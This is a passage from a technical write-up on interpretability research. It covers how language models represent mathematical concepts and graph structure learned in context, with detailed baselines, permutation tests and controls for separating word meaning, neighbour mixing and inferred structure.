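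The word-statistics ratios showed the same decline with distance as the model's ratios. When Gangloff removed the part of the model's ratios that the word-statistics ratios predicted, the remainder no longer declined with distance. Leaving out texts that named an ancestor made almost no difference, and replacing the generated texts with Wikipedia articles gave the same chance-level results for ancestors and direction.

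These statistics describe the texts that the model read in the experiment, whereas the theories of circles and trees concern a model's training text. The baseline therefore supports an even simpler explanation, that texts about fields and texts about rings use similar vocabulary and the activation at the end of a text reflects that vocabulary.

Word statistics also identified which concept a text was about much better than the concept vectors did, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.72 to 0.79. The comparison is a little unfair because the word statistics came from the whole text and the concept vectors from only the last token. Averaging the activations over all tokens raised the models' AUROC to between 0.95 and 0.97.

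Gangloff also looked for regular steps between concepts. A group is a monoid with inverses, and a division ring is a ring with inverses, so the step from *monoid* to *group* might resemble the step from *ring* to *division ring*. Steps that add the same requirement had an average cosine of only 0.03 to 0.06, compared with 0.17 when the steps were computed from word statistics.

Steering with the concept vectors had little effect. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding the vector of a more general structure to texts about a specific one raised the use of the general structure's name from 0.51 to 0.73 times per 100 words. With unrelated prompts, such as a question about how many seconds there are in a week, the name almost never appeared. Gangloff used the Jacobian lens to find the direction that most strongly leads the model to write each name, and the concept vectors were nearly at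 right angles to these directions. A concept vector can thus represent what a text is about without making the model write about it.

### The right-angle test on mathematical concepts

The study also repeated Kiho Park and colleagues' test of whether a parent concept's vector is at right angles to the difference between the child and parent vectors, which would give a cosine of 0. With their estimator, the average cosine was −0.67 to −0.68 for real parents and −0.70 for random unrelated concepts.

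Unrelated vectors of equal length give about −0.71, because the parent appears on both sides of the comparison. More generally, if the child and parent vectors have equal length and a cosine of $\rho$, the result is

$$\cos(c-p,\ p) = -\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

By this formula, −0.67 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.1 between a child and its parent. With this estimator, the two look almost unrelated, even though their simpler concept vectors were considerably similar.

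Gangloff points out that these concepts have multi-token names and are defined by texts, while the original test used single words. Another likely reason is that the parent and child here had separate sets of texts. In the original test, the parent's list also included the child's words, which pushes the cosine towards 0.

### Questions that recover membership

The models contained information that the concept vectors didn't show. Gangloff tested a related directed relation, whether an object is an instance of a structure. The informative cases are objects that are closely connected with a structure but aren't instances of it. For example, in an abelian group, the order in which two elements are combined makes no difference, as in the addition of integers. The group of rearrangements of three objects, called $S_3$, is closely connected with abelian groups but isn't abelian.

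Texts about $S_3$ scored higher on the vector for abelian groups than texts about the whole numbers did. $S_3$ is the standard first example of a non-abelian group, so texts about it often discuss the property it lacks. The vectors were also insensitive to negation, much as BERT was with robins, so *is a field* and *is not a field* scored nearly the same.

Gangloff got much better results with a probe trained to judge statements such as *the whole numbers are a field* from the activation at the last token, and tested on structures absent from its training. The probe separated true statements from near misses with an AUROC of about 0.85 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.98 in the 32-billion-parameter one. With word counts as input instead of activations, the same probe scored 0.20, worse than guessing, and 0.58 when Gangloff held out objects instead of structures.

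The word-count baseline is a linear probe that scores each word separately, so it can't represent which object goes with which structure. This matters less among statements about the same object, where the baseline reached 0.72 and the activations reached 0.90 to 0.98. The activations clearly contain more information than the words of the statement, but the model could still have learned the facts from co-occurrence in its training text.

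Gangloff then built a new concept vector from questions of the form *Is x a c?*, using the activation at the name of the object. The vector is the average activation for objects that are instances of *c* minus the average for objects that aren't. On new objects, this question vector scored 0.82 to 0.89, while the ordinary concept vector scored 0.44 to 0.52. On the texts about objects, the question vector scored 0.73 to 0.89, compared with 0.61 to 0.64 for word statistics. The activations therefore did contain the information, but averaging over texts on a topic had missed it.

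But on those texts, the question vector got at most two of six close comparisons right, such as the whole numbers against $S_3$. The object's name also comes before the structure in the question, so the vector can only pick up properties that the model already associates with the object. The test covers only objects and structures, so it doesn't show that question vectors could recover the arrows between structures, such as the one from fields to rings.

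### Why directed relations are the sharper test

Co-occurrence counts are symmetric, so the closeness of *dog* and *animal* doesn't show which one is the category. A model that correctly identifies the category in unfamiliar pairs must have used other information, such as the word order in *every field is a ring*. Directed relations are therefore a better test than symmetric ones of whether a model represents more than association.

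Models have done poorly on such tests so far. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* measured how well three models captured the direction of six relations, on a scale where 0 is chance. The best score was 0.18, for hypernymy in a Llama model, compared with 0.06 for fixed word vectors. For hyponymy, the fixed vectors scored 0.11 and the three models scored between 0.06 and 0.17. Diera and Scherp also tested for direction, by reversing their word pairs, but their results were less certain.

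Simple statistics can also partly reveal the direction of a relation. General words tend to be more common, so frequency alone can often identify the category. Even a symmetric table can contain some information about direction. In the seven-word tree, the strongest pattern has values of about 0.48 for *organism*, 0.47 for *plant* and *animal*, and 0.28 for the four words at the bottom. A probe could use these values to tell general words from specific ones without comparing the two words in a pair.

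Near misses avoid much of this problem because co-occurrence favours the wrong answer. For example, $S_3$ appears in discussions of abelian groups because it is not abelian, so a model that relied on co-occurrence would wrongly accept it as abelian.

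## Designing controls for a relation-prompt experiment

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether Llama 3.1 8B can learn from a prompt which animals belong together. The researcher picks four birds (*robin*, *owl*, *duck* and *eagle*), four fish, four mammals and four insects, and links every pair of animals of the same kind, which makes 24 links in four separate groups. Four more links, such as *duck* to *trout*, join the groups in a loop so that a walk can move between them. The researcher writes out a walk of 1,400 words, averages each word's activations over the last 50 positions, and plots the averages with PCA, as Park and colleagues did for the grid.

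The plot shows four clusters, one for each kind of animal, but three explanations would predict this result. The model may have inferred the groups from the walk. The words' familiar meanings could also put robins and owls together, since both are birds. Neighbour mixing could have the same effect, because *robin* follows another bird every time it appears. Longer walks wouldn't distinguish these explanations, because all three would still predict the same clusters. The researcher needs prompts for which they predict different results.

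### Moving the words and shuffling them

One control prompt keeps the graph and the sixteen words but moves the words to new nodes. Random reassignment would leave about a fifth of the links joining two animals of the same kind, because each animal shares its kind with 3 of the other 15. It is better to put one bird, one fish, one mammal and one insect in every group and to make the four extra links join different kinds, so that every link conflicts with the animals' familiar grouping by kind.

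If the words now cluster by their new groups, their familiar meanings can't be the reason. If they still cluster by kind, the new groups may appear only in later components, as in the experiment with the shuffled week, so the researcher should compute the Dirichlet energy for both sets of links. One reassignment isn't enough, because a single word may behave oddly. Lepori and colleagues used 50 assignments to show a map forming on a 5×5 grid and 1,000 to measure predictions. Reassignment can't distinguish neighbour mixing from inference, because both follow the new graph.

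Shuffling the words in the prompt keeps each word's count but removes the graph. Each word then follows all the others about equally often, so the traces of preceding words average out to nearly the same vector for every word. Any clusters that remain must come from the words' familiar meanings.

The control has to shuffle a walk word by word, because shuffling it even in blocks of four words would preserve about three quarters of the neighbouring pairs, and with them most of the graph. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) shuffled ordinary texts of 1,024 tokens, using block sizes from 256 tokens down to single tokens.

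Their results also show that the effect of shuffling can depend on which activations the researcher keeps. They measured intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which a cloud of activations spreads. When they used all the tokens in a prompt, shuffling raised the peak of this measure, but an earlier study that used only the last token of each prompt found that shuffling lowered it. A researcher should therefore choose the token positions and the averaging window in advance and use them for every condition.

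A third condition puts each word in a neutral sentence, such as *The next word is robin*. The neutral words have to come before the animal, because later words can't affect its activation. Every animal then follows the same word, so neighbour mixing adds the same trace to all sixteen. PCA subtracts this trace when it centres the data. This gives the familiar arrangement with no other animals in the prompt. But a short sentence differs from a long walk in many ways, so the shuffled list is the fairer comparison for the walk.

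### A simulated null

The next control needs no language model. The researcher gives each word a random vector of 4,096 numbers and goes through the actual walk, setting the simulated activation at each position to the current word's vector plus $s$ times the previous word's vector. The researcher then averages over the last 50 positions, runs PCA and computes the energy with the same code as for the model. The researcher repeats the whole procedure several hundred times with new vectors.

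The simulation tests whether the averaging and PCA produce clusters by themselves when $s=0$, and shows what neighbour mixing would add when $s>0$. The simulation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* gave each word the exact average of its neighbours. But in the animal walk, *robin* appears fewer than three times in a typical window of 50 words, so its real average may miss a neighbour or count one twice. A simulation that uses the same walk and window includes this noise.

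The weak point is $s$, because a researcher can get a clearer or fainter map by choosing a different value. The shuffled list offers a way to measure the mixing instead. It has no graph, but every word still has a predecessor, so the researcher can fit

$$h_t \approx m + a_{w_t} + b_{w_{t-1}}$$

to the model's activations. Here $m$ is the same at every position, $a$ depends on the current word and $b$ on the previous one. The predicted average for word $i$ in the walk is then

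$$\hat h_i = m + a_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} b_j$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of words linked to $i$. In practice the researcher would use the predecessors that actually occurred in the window. Since $b$ can point in any direction, this version doesn't assume that the trace of *owl* resembles *owl*.

If the predicted map matches the real one, the researcher has no reason to look beyond mixing. If the real map is much clearer, something besides mixing is contributing, but it needn't be inference. It could be traces of words further back. The later layers also add the model's prediction of the next word to the same activation, and in a walk the likely next words are the current word's neighbours. Copying alone could therefore make a late-layer map clearer than mixing would.

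### Why random features are a weak test

As a control, researchers often run a probe on random numbers in place of activations. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, this probe scored an AUROC of around 0.5 at identifying which words were linked, and real activations scored clearly higher. But features unrelated to the walk score 0.5, so almost anything related to it would score higher.

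Suppose the random vectors first go through one full-strength round of neighbour mixing on a 4×4 grid. The average squared distance is then 1.33 between linked words and about 2.60 between unlinked ones. Projecting the vectors onto two random directions, with no training at all, would give

$$\text{AUROC} \approx \frac{2.60}{1.33 + 2.60} \approx 0.66$$

This figure is rough because it uses average distances and assumes that the trace points in the same direction as the word. It is still a much more useful baseline than 0.5, and a trained probe might do better.

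Baselines can differ in what they test, as an experiment on a different subject shows. *Riding Brainwaves in LLM Space* (Subramanian, Bettadapura and Sathish, 2026) used a model's activations to predict the electrical brain activity of 30 people as they read individual words, with a separate probe for each person. The average correlation was 0.183 using the model's activations, 0.057 using GloVe (a set of fixed word embeddings), and 0.010 using a fixed random vector for each word. The comparison with random vectors shows that the probe can't produce this correlation from arbitrary vectors, but the comparison with GloVe is needed to show how much the model adds to ordinary word meaning.

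They also replaced the 50 strongest principal components with 50 random directions in the activation space, and the correlation hardly changed (0.179). The information was therefore spread widely, and there is little reason to interpret the particular components in that experiment. For the animals, the equivalent of GloVe would be to use the activations from the neutral sentences as starting vectors in the simulated null.

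### Links that the walk never uses

To test for inference more directly, the researcher can leave some links out of the walk. Suppose *robin* and *owl* never appear next to each other, but both appear next to *duck* and *eagle*. A model that has inferred the group should treat *robin* and *owl* as linked anyway. The researcher should use reassigned words for this test, so the four members of a group are really a mixture of kinds. (The names here just mark positions in the graph.)

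But neighbour mixing also brings *robin* and *owl* closer together, because they share two neighbours. With random vectors and full-strength mixing, the expected squared distances are:

| Pair | Squared distance |
|---|---|
| *robin* and *owl*, link in the walk | 0.89 |
| *robin* and *owl*, link left out | 2.0 |
| *robin* and a fish that shares no neighbour with it | 3.0 |

The last two rows assume that the walk leaves out one such link in every group. Mixing predicts that the unused pair will be closer than unrelated pairs, so finding this doesn't show that the model filled in the missing link. The right comparison is with the simulated distance for the same pair. A square grid also reduces the problem, because two adjacent words never share a neighbour. If the walk never uses their link, they are no closer than unrelated words after one round of mixing.

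The model's predictions are a second measure. If *robin* and *owl* never occurred as a pair, exact copying would not favour *owl* after *robin*. But mixing makes the activation of *robin* similar to that of *duck*, which *owl* has followed many times, so approximate copying could predict *owl* even when the words are reassigned. A high probability for the missing neighbour therefore rules out word-for-word copying but not approximate copying.

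Questions about words two steps apart need similar controls. The few-shot paper left out every question whose answer appeared exactly two positions before or after the given word in the walk. It also excluded straight-line graphs, because a model could often answer by copying the word from two positions earlier.

### Removing the map and something of equal size

All the conditions so far test where the map comes from. To test whether the model uses the map, the researcher removes its directions and compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing other directions. The other directions should generally be equal in number and hold as much of the variance among the words. jackransome matched only the number, and the few-shot paper matched the number and the size of the change but not the variance.

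Later principal components of the same word averages are a better source of control directions, provided that they show no trace of the graph. They hold less variance than the map by definition, but the researcher can make up for that by removing only part of the map:

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\, UU^\top (h - \bar h), \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{V_{\text{control}}/V_{\text{map}}}$$

The columns of $U$ are the map's directions, $\bar h$ is the average over all the words, and each $V$ is the share of variance that a set of directions accounts for. For example, if the map's two components account for 40% of the variance and the two control components account for 10%, $\alpha$ is 0.5. Halving each word's position on the map then changes the activations by as much, on average, as removing the control components. Neither change takes the activations far from their usual range.

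The researcher should find the directions using some walks and remove them on other walks that keep the same assignment of words to positions. jackransome's planes changed when the words changed positions, so directions found with one assignment may not capture the map in another.

The few-shot paper acknowledges that its control covers the removal of unrelated directions, but not interventions on other information that the task requires. Even when the variance is matched, removing the map could also damage copying by making the words harder to tell apart. To check for this, the researcher can give the model a shuffled list of the sixteen words twice in a row, remove the same directions, and measure how well the model repeats the list. This task requires telling the words apart, but it doesn't require the graph. If accuracy falls as much on this task as on the walk, the removal probably damaged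 the information that distinguishes the words.

The table sets out what each explanation predicts if it is the only one at work.

| Condition | Familiar meaning | Neighbour mixing | Inferred structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original walk | clusters by kind | clusters by kind | clusters by kind |
| Words reassigned | clusters by kind | clusters by new group | clusters by new group |
| Words in shuffled order | clusters by kind | no clusters | no clusters |
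| Neutral sentences | clusters by kind | no clusters | no clusters |
| Simulation with measured mixing, words reassigned | no match with the model's map | same map as the model's | fainter map than the model's |
| Link left out, words reassigned | pair as far apart as any other two kinds | pair as close as in the simulation | pair closer than in the simulation |
| Map removed, words reassigned | no new map to remove | any extra loss also affects repeating | extra loss mainly on the walk |

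The explanations can also be true together. The reassigned words might cluster weakly by kind and strongly by new group, so the researcher should report the size of each effect, not just which cell of the table fits best.

### Matched word sets

Even the clusters in the neutral sentences may reflect word frequency instead of meaning, as in the comparison of common animal words with rare tool words. The four kinds should therefore be similar in word frequency, word length, number of tokens and vector norm. Kapl and colleagues started with 250 nouns from 18 fields of meaning, kept those that were a single token after a space, and took the 64 with the lowest token IDs. Many tokenisers number common tokens first, so this is an easy way to select frequent words, but it doesn't match one group of words with another.

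He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, matched words much more thoroughly. They studied the unembedding, the table of output vectors that a model uses to score each possible next token, at 32 points during the training of Pythia models. For each of 35 WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals, they trained a probe to tell the category's tokens from all the others. In the 160-million-parameter model, median accuracy rose from 0.499 (chance is 0.5) at the start of training to 0.874 at the end.

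The experiment used three controls. The first was a probe that received only a token's frequency, length, vector norm, spacing and type (such as lower-case word or number), not the vector itself. The second was a probe trained to recognise random sets of tokens with the same mix of these properties as the real category. The third shuffled the category labels, but only among tokens with similar properties. The first probe predicted some categories well early in training, so the controls were needed. By step 1,000 of 143,000, however, all 35 categories scored above the 95th percentile of both the random sets and the shuffled labels.

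One of those categories, nouns for relations, turned out to be spurious. The vocabulary has separate tokens for variants such as *dog* and *Dog*, and 37% of the category tokens in the test sets had a variant in the training set. When He and colleagues kept all variants of a word on the same side of the split, the median final accuracy fell only to 0.841. But accuracy for nouns for relations, a category with just 24 tokens from 14 words, fell to 0.500 at every point in training. The category had passed the matched controls because they didn't account for spelling variants.

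Matching can also remove too much. If a word's meaning affects its vector norm, matching on norm hides part of a real difference. Sixteen words leave little choice, so exact matches on four properties may not exist. Researchers can then estimate the effect of each property by regression and subtract it, although simple regression removes only linear effects. When Subramanian and colleagues did this for frequency, length, position in the sentence and predictability, their correlation fell only from 0.183 to 0.169.

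### Permuting the word labels

Sixteen words have 120 pairwise distances, but distances that share a word aren't independent. If the activation of *eagle* is unusual, all 15 of its distances will be large. An ordinary p-value for the correlation between these distances and the number of steps between the words on the graph assumes 120 independent observations, so it can be far too small.

Permuting the word labels avoids this. The researcher leaves the table of distances unchanged, assigns the sixteen names to its rows in a random order, uses the same order for the columns, and recomputes the correlation. This is known as a Mantel test. After $B$ permutations, the p-value is

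$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of permuted scores at least as high as the real one}}{1 + B}$$

The formula adds 1 because the real labelling counts as one of the possible arrangements. With 20 permutations, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. He and colleagues used 20 permutations for each category and type of null, so a category could only just reach the usual 5% level. They describe the test as a check for confounds. To correct for 35 categories by dividing 0.05 by 35, they would have needed at least 699 permutations. For another test they used 200 random draws, which allow a p-value as low as about 0.005.

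Permuting the labels of a finished distance table takes almost no time, so a researcher with sixteen words can easily run 9,999 permutations. Small graphs have few distinct arrangements, which limits how low the p-value can go. The seven days of the week can form only 360 different rings, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/360, or about 0.003. The four seasons can form only three rings, so even a perfect match gives a p-value of 1/3.

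A low p-value doesn't favour any of the three explanations. In the original animal walk, the words' familiar meanings alone would probably make the map fit the graph far better than permuted labels do, even if word order had no effect on the model. The test is more useful for the reassigned words, where a good fit shows that the prompt had an effect.

The result also applies only to these sixteen words and these walks. To get a more general result, the researcher has to repeat the experiment with new words and assignments and treat each assignment as one observation. Kapl and colleagues did something similar in 200 trials. In each trial they drew a new assignment and one walk from every starting word, then averaged the scores. They calculated the standard error over the trials, because treating every walk as a separate observation would have made the results look more certain than they were.

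### Searching over layers, windows and components

The researcher may not know in advance where to look for a map. With 32 layers, three window lengths and six pairs of the first four components, there are 576 possible plots. The best of them is likely to look quite good even if the labels are random.

Searching is fine if the test includes the search. For each permutation of the labels, the researcher scores all 576 combinations and keeps the highest:

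$$T = \max_{\ell,\,w,\,c} \; r_{\ell,w,c}$$

where $r_{\ell,w,c}$ is the fit to the graph at layer $\ell$ with window $w$ and components $c$. The real maximum then competes with the permuted maxima. PCA itself doesn't need repeating, because it never uses the labels, but the choice of components does. The same permutation has to apply to all the layers and windows, since their results are related. Comparing the real maximum with permutations of the winning plot alone would leave out the search and give a p-value that is too low.

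A simpler option is to choose the layer, window and components on half of the assignments and report the score on the other half. When He and colleagues looked for the point in training whose output vectors best decoded a set of activations, they chose it on a random half of the items and measured accuracy on the rest. Elsewhere they chose and scored on the same items, and they correctly describe that result as an upper bound.

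Experimenters may also search over prompt lengths. For each model and graph, Lepori and colleagues chose the length at which the activation distances correlated best with the graph, averaged over the last and third-to-last layers. This suited their aim of showing that models failed even when the map was clear. But the correlation at that length would be a poor estimate of how clear the map usually is.

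### What to run first

With limited time or computing power, the original walk can wait, because every explanation predicts the same result for it. A sensible order is:

1. Simulate the planned walks with random vectors. If the simulated plots already show clear clusters, a similar plot from the model will be weak evidence, and the experiment needs a better measure.
2. Match the words, and choose the layer, window and score on a few assignments that won't appear in the final results.
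3. Run the model on about 20 new assignments, each as a walk and as a shuffled list. This takes 40 prompts of 1,400 words, or 56,000 words in all.
4. Fit the mixing equation to the shuffled lists and compare its prediction with the map from the walks. If they agree, stop here and report that neighbour mixing is enough to explain the map.
5. If the real map is clearer than the prediction, leave some links out of the walk, preferably on a grid, and look at earlier layers, where the model's guess about the next word should have less influence.
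6. Leave the removal experiment until last. It needs new directions for every assignment, a control matched for variance and the repeated-list task, and it is worth the effort only if the earlier steps leave something to explain.
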